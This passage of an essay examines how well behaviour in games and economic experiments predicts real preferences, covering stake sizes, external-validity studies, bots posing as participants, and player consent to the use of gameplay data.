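Each young man now counts as 0.29 of a person (0.2 ÷ 0.7) and each of the others as 2.67 people (0.8 ÷ 0.3). The result is less precise, because 300 people now account for 80% of the total weight. It is about as precise as a result from a random sample of 460.

Reweighting also assumes that the other visitors think like the other adults who stayed away. If only 55% of those adults want the car to stay on course, the true figure is about 56%, and reweighting has doubled the error from 10 percentage points to 20. Researchers can use census data to correct for age, sex and education, but censuses don't measure curiosity or a liking for games, which probably draw many people to research games.

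Laboratories recruit from narrower groups than commercial games do. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) used a list of about 5,000 volunteers, mostly current and former students of the University of London. But people who play commercial games have chosen the game and can leave whenever they like. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied 81,174 people who tested the Korean online fantasy game ArcheAge before its release. Players who quit early were more likely to kill other players' characters than those who stayed to the end. A model trained only on players who stayed would therefore learn from a more peaceful group than the players as a whole.

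Keeping the records of people who quit helps with that problem. Another problem is that if players of one game take more risks than players of a second, the first game may encourage risk, or reckless people may prefer it. Comparing the same people in different situations helps separate these explanations. Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026), in *Change is Hard*, did this by following 4,830 people who played both of the games they compared. But all of these people had played at least 50 competitive matches of each game, so the results may not apply to occasional players.

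### Points and play

Players learn from the score what they are supposed to want. A generous person may keep every onion because the game looks like a soup contest, just as an honest person may bluff at poker. A researcher who infers selfishness from those moves has mistaken pursuing the game's goal for a motive the player has outside the game.

Play also encourages people to try things they would never do outside the game. Kang and colleagues describe a plague that spread between players in the online game World of Warcraft because of a programming error. Some players deliberately infected crowds, and some sold fake cures. Others healed the sick, or went off to die alone to avoid infecting anyone. Inverse reinforcement learning could easily infer that the players who infected crowds wanted to make people ill, when they may only have wanted to see what would happen.

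The ArcheAge test ran for about 11 weeks, after which the company deleted every character and everything the players owned. As the end approached and progress stopped mattering, players completed far fewer quests and largely stopped developing their characters. Much of their earlier effort was therefore probably meant to help them in later play, rather than a sign that they liked quests. While the game continues, it is hard to tell these motives apart by looking at players' moves.

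How players treated each other changed less. The game counts killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalises it. Murders became more common relative to permitted fighting in roughly the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed any in the final two weeks. Players also sent more messages and formed more groups, and the tone of their chat became slightly more positive. Murder had been most common at the start. Kang and colleagues suspect that players were then trying out the combat system and attacking newcomers who didn't expect it. A researcher could reduce this kind of noise by giving people time to experiment before recording the play to be studied.

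### Whether small payments reveal what people do with large ones

Most experiments use money instead of points or alongside them, but usually not much. In the St. Louis ultimatum games, a responder who rejected $3 put only 15 cents at risk. Some people who refuse an unfair offer when so little is at stake might accept it if the money would pay their rent.

The choice rule shows why we can't learn from small stakes alone whether a responder's dislike of an unfair split grows with the sum. Suppose a proposer always offers 20% of the sum and the responder has a choice consistency of β = 1. The responder's dislike of the split could be worth $3 whatever the sum, or it could be worth 30% of the sum.

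| Sum to divide | Offer | Accepts, if the dislike is always $3 | Accepts, if the dislike is 30% of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | 27% | 27% |
| $20 | $4 | 73% | 12% |
| $50 | $10 | More than 99% | Less than 1% |

Any number of $10 games would fit both accounts equally well, though they make opposite predictions about larger sums.

Experiments with large sums are expensive, so researchers have run them where the same money buys more. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports one from Indonesia, where the sum reached three times what the average participant spent in a month. In that experiment, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose, while proposers offered much the same share.

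In such tests, proposers who fear rejection rarely make very low offers, so researchers see few responses to them. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed their experiment to produce low offers often, and used much larger sums than earlier studies had. They ran it in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India. As the stakes rose, the rejection rate for equivalent offers fell towards zero. They found that how much money participants had at the start made no significant difference.

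This is strong evidence against the last column of the table. The column before it is probably too simple as well, because earlier experiments had found that people still rejected offers when the stakes were substantially higher. People's dislike of an unfair split seems to grow with the sum, but more slowly than the sum. If so, an AI negotiator that learned from games played for pennies would predict far too many refusals in a negotiation over a house.

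The evidence on offers is less consistent. Unlike the Indonesian proposers, the online participants in *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* offered a smaller share as the sum grew, both in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept whatever the first player gives. In *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, Rotella, Larney and Barclay brought together 31 studies because earlier results conflicted and many experiments had too few participants to detect an effect.

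Researchers with a limited budget can pay one randomly chosen round in full instead of paying a little for every round. They can also vary the sum within the study, which would show how a motive such as dislike of unfairness changes with the stakes, but would give no direct evidence about sums larger than the largest tested.

### From the laboratory to the street

Games differ from daily life in more than their stakes. The economists Steven Levitt and John List point out that people in an experiment also know that someone is watching, choose from a restricted list of options and lack the context that would normally guide them. All of these differences could weaken carry-over, the degree to which a person's choices in a game match their choices outside it.

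Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested whether behaviour in games carries over to real life by watching what players did when they thought they had finished. At the London School of Economics, 363 people signed up for three sessions in one week. In the first, they reported how often they had helped others or given money in the past. In the second, they played seven games that economists use to measure generosity, trust and cooperation. In the third, they did an unrelated task, received £30 each in notes and coins, and left on their own. Outside, a research assistant approached each person with one of five requests.

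| Request | People who faced it | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

The researchers correlated eight kinds of decision in the games with behaviour in each of these five situations, and with the three requests for money combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Correlations with people's self-reported past behaviour were little better, and none was above 0.2.

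This is good evidence that the games don't predict such behaviour strongly, but it can't rule out a weak link. Each person faced only one request, so the correlations for individual requests are based on at most 73 people, and often far fewer. Only the correlations that pool the three money requests use more, up to 180 people. With 50 people, a real correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected. The request involving boxes was also a poor test, because nearly everyone helped, which left little variation for the games to predict.

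Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reviewed earlier studies and found that 39.7% of the correlations between behaviour in games and behaviour outside them were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The true average may be lower, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link.

Players were far more consistent inside the laboratory. About two-thirds of the correlations between their decisions in different games were significant, most of them positive. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez regard this as fairly high consistency. So a model could predict a person's choices in a new game and still be of little use for predicting what that person does outside the laboratory.

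### Making the game more like life

One remedy is to bring parts of the real situation into the game. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), participants, mostly students, played versions of the dictator game with €5 or just under. A few days later, they returned for an unrelated session, received €15 in cash and walked through a university square where an assistant was collecting for charity. The researchers compared what each person gave in the game with what they gave in the square.

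| Who received the money in the game | Where the player's money came from | How the player gave it | Correlation with the gift in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | The experimenter | By computer | 0.21 |
| A charity | The experimenter | By computer | 0.18 |
| A charity | A typing task | By computer | 0.58 |
| A charity | A typing task | In person, into a bucket | 0.65 |

Changing the recipient to a charity made no difference to the correlation, but it rose substantially when people gave away money they had earned. People who gave nothing in the square had given almost €2 on average when the experimenter supplied the money for the charity, so gifts of that kind may be a poor guide to what people do with their own money. Meeting the collector face to face raised the correlation slightly more, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

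The researchers also emailed everyone a link to information about volunteering, to see who would look at it. None of the changes to the games helped predict who did. The 0.65 therefore means that the game became good at predicting one kind of gift, not that it became a better measure of generosity in general. In the last version, a person who has just earned some money meets a woman with a bucket and decides how much to give to charity, then does nearly the same thing in the square.

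Designers of simulation games should first decide which behaviour outside the game matters to them. A designer who wants to know how nurses share work on a busy ward should probably build a ward with tired colleagues and real interruptions, then check the predictions against actual shifts. Results from the onion kitchen would be a weak substitute, even if many people played it.

### The mapping principle

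Dmitri Williams, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, proposed a way to think about such cases in 2008. By mapping, he meant the extent to which people behave in a virtual space as they do in a real one. Kang and colleagues cite his mapping principle as stating that players' behaviour is not very far from real-world behaviour. Williams himself treated that as an open question, to which the answer could differ from one behaviour to the next. His framework asks a researcher to check several things:

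- whether the game contains the behaviour in question at all, and whether the measure of it agrees with other measures and predicts anything outside the game
- whether the behaviour involves one person, a pair, a small group or a whole society
- who the players are and what they came for
- how the game world works, including whether it lasts, whether it encourages role-play and what a given act costs
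- whether the claim is that life affects the game or that the game affects life

What a player gives up or risks by acting may be the most important of these, because a comparison is convincing only if players feel the risks as strongly as they would outside the game. Giving an onion to a stranger takes a few seconds, so it might stand for holding a door open, but it is a much worse stand-in for lending a colleague a month's pay. Gao's war game is similarly limited. It can show how people misread a defensive move, but the troops are simulated, so nobody has to explain real deaths to a family.

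Most of the cases where behaviour in games carries over well involve large groups. Castronova's *Online Behavior is Real* summarises two 2009 papers which found that economic behaviour in virtual worlds matches real behaviour, both for individual decisions and for whole economies. *Analyses of a Virtual World* (2016) reports striking statistical similarities between real societies and the social structures that players formed in Pardus, an online game that opened in 2004.

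Group results like these don't imply that a particular player behaves the same way in the game and in real life. Prices in a virtual market can rise when money becomes plentiful, as economists would expect, even if the players who save the most in the game spend freely outside it. An AI partner that has to predict one person therefore needs evidence about individuals.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that preferences carry over, though only between one game and another. In League of Legends, players choose a character before a team match and can't change it, so it helps to specialise. In Teamfight Tactics, from the same company, the game offers pieces at random, so it helps to be flexible. Players tended to bring the same preference for variety or routine to both games, although people who cared only about winning should have specialised in the first and varied their play in the second.

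That makes their style of play look like something about the person and not just a response to the rules. It could be a motive, such as enjoying variety, or a habit, and we can't tell which from the records. Both activities are competitive online games, so the result doesn't show whether the same style carries over to everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

Researchers disagree about how closely behaviour in games can be compared with behaviour in life. Lehdonvirta argues that the term "virtual world" leads researchers to make wrong assumptions when they design studies. Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, is more hopeful. He thinks a direct mapping is sometimes too much to expect, but that where it fails, researchers should be able to find out why and allow for it. The experiments with earned money support his view, since researchers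 found one reason for the failure and largely removed it. The experiments also suggest that researchers have to repeat this work for each new behaviour.

### Whether the player is a person

All of this assumes that a person made the moves, which online studies can no longer take for granted. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that an AI system he had built to answer surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that real people use AI in studies too. About a third of those they recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

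The second problem is especially harmful for research on reasons. If a player makes a move and then pastes in a chatbot's explanation, the move is the player's own, but the explanation is only a plausible one that a model generated for someone in that position. It may also read better than anything the player would have written.

Live play makes casual cheating harder. Nobody has time to consult a chatbot during a 60-second kitchen round, and a remark spoken during play is harder to outsource than a paragraph written afterwards. But someone who wants to collect many participants' fees can set up an agent to play. Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Game-TARS can already play a wide range of games. Software can also produce a convincing human voice, so a recording does not prove that the participant is human.

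Slips can help reveal whether AI agents are playing in place of people. In the ARC-AGI-3 records, people slipped about once per play, while agents rarely did, so a study in which hardly anyone presses a wrong key deserves suspicion. But excluding individuals because they make few slips would be risky. Some people play neatly and speak in full sentences, and removing them would make the sample look more confused than people in general are. A cheat could also instruct an agent to make mistakes.

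The most dependable check for bots is probably to supervise some participants, in a room or on a live video call, and ask them unexpected questions. If the unsupervised online players differ sharply from the supervised ones, the researcher has reason to look for bots, although being watched may explain part of the difference. Supervision costs more per person, which again favours small samples of people who live near a university.

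### Consent by licence agreement

Players of commercial games are less likely than participants hired for a study to be bots, but they may not know that they are being studied. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's researchers got recordings of *Bleeding Edge*, the combat game in which people fled more often than they fought. The game's servers saved every match, partly so that players could watch their old games and partly for research. The files contained the game's state and every player's controller inputs.

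The researchers trained an agent to imitate players, using 9,875 hours of play recorded between September 2020 and October 2022. When players first logged in, they accepted a licence agreement that covered the recording. A separate agreement between the researchers and the game studio governed this use of the data, and an ethics board approved it. The researchers removed each player's Xbox user ID before training.

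These are real safeguards, and many companies probably do less. The weakest part is the player's agreement. Someone who accepts a licence to start a game has little reason to read it and can't refuse the research without giving up the game. Players also agree before their first match, and the agreement covers years of recordings. A player might be happy to help researchers fix an unfair map but object to helping train a machine that plays like them.

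Kang and colleagues worked under similar terms. Their contract with ArcheAge's developer prevented them from receiving data that directly identified players, and they did not try to identify anyone. But their records included chat, where people may mention their names, schools or illnesses to friends.

Removing names doesn't make detailed play anonymous, because the moves can identify a person. In 2021 members of the team behind the chess model Maia showed that a program given 100 of a player's games could pick that player out from thousands with 98% accuracy. If people also keep their habits from one game to the next, as Chen and colleagues' players did, it may become possible to link their accounts even when the names differ. Voice recordings can also reveal a player's accent, rough age and mood, as well as background sounds such as a child crying in the next room.

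The results of this research can be more sensitive than the recordings of play. A well-tested model of a player might include estimates of how much they care about others' losses, how far ahead they plan and how easily they give in to temptation. An artificial partner could use those estimates to help the player, but a company could also use them to decide when to offer a tired player something to buy.

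Gameplay is also becoming valuable to businesses with no interest in any particular player. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that General Intuition, a company that grew out of the clip-sharing app Medal, had raised about $134 million to train AI agents on video-game footage. Medal's users were uploading around two billion clips a year. The studio that made the game, the player who made the moves and the app that stores the video each have some claim to a clip, but the player usually has the least say in what happens to it.

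It would be fairer to ask players for consent to AI training separately from consent to play, and to ask again when the purpose changes. Sharing their voice would be a further choice, because many people who don't mind sharing their moves would not want a stranger to hear what goes on in their home. Researchers who study players' reasons can't simply delete the audio after transcribing it, since they may need it to check what a language model changed. They can limit access to a few people and set a date for destroying it.

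Players should also be able to withdraw, but they need to know the limits of that right. A researcher can delete a recording in seconds, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it may require retraining the model. A waiting period between recording and training would give players time to change their minds while deleting the recording is still enough.
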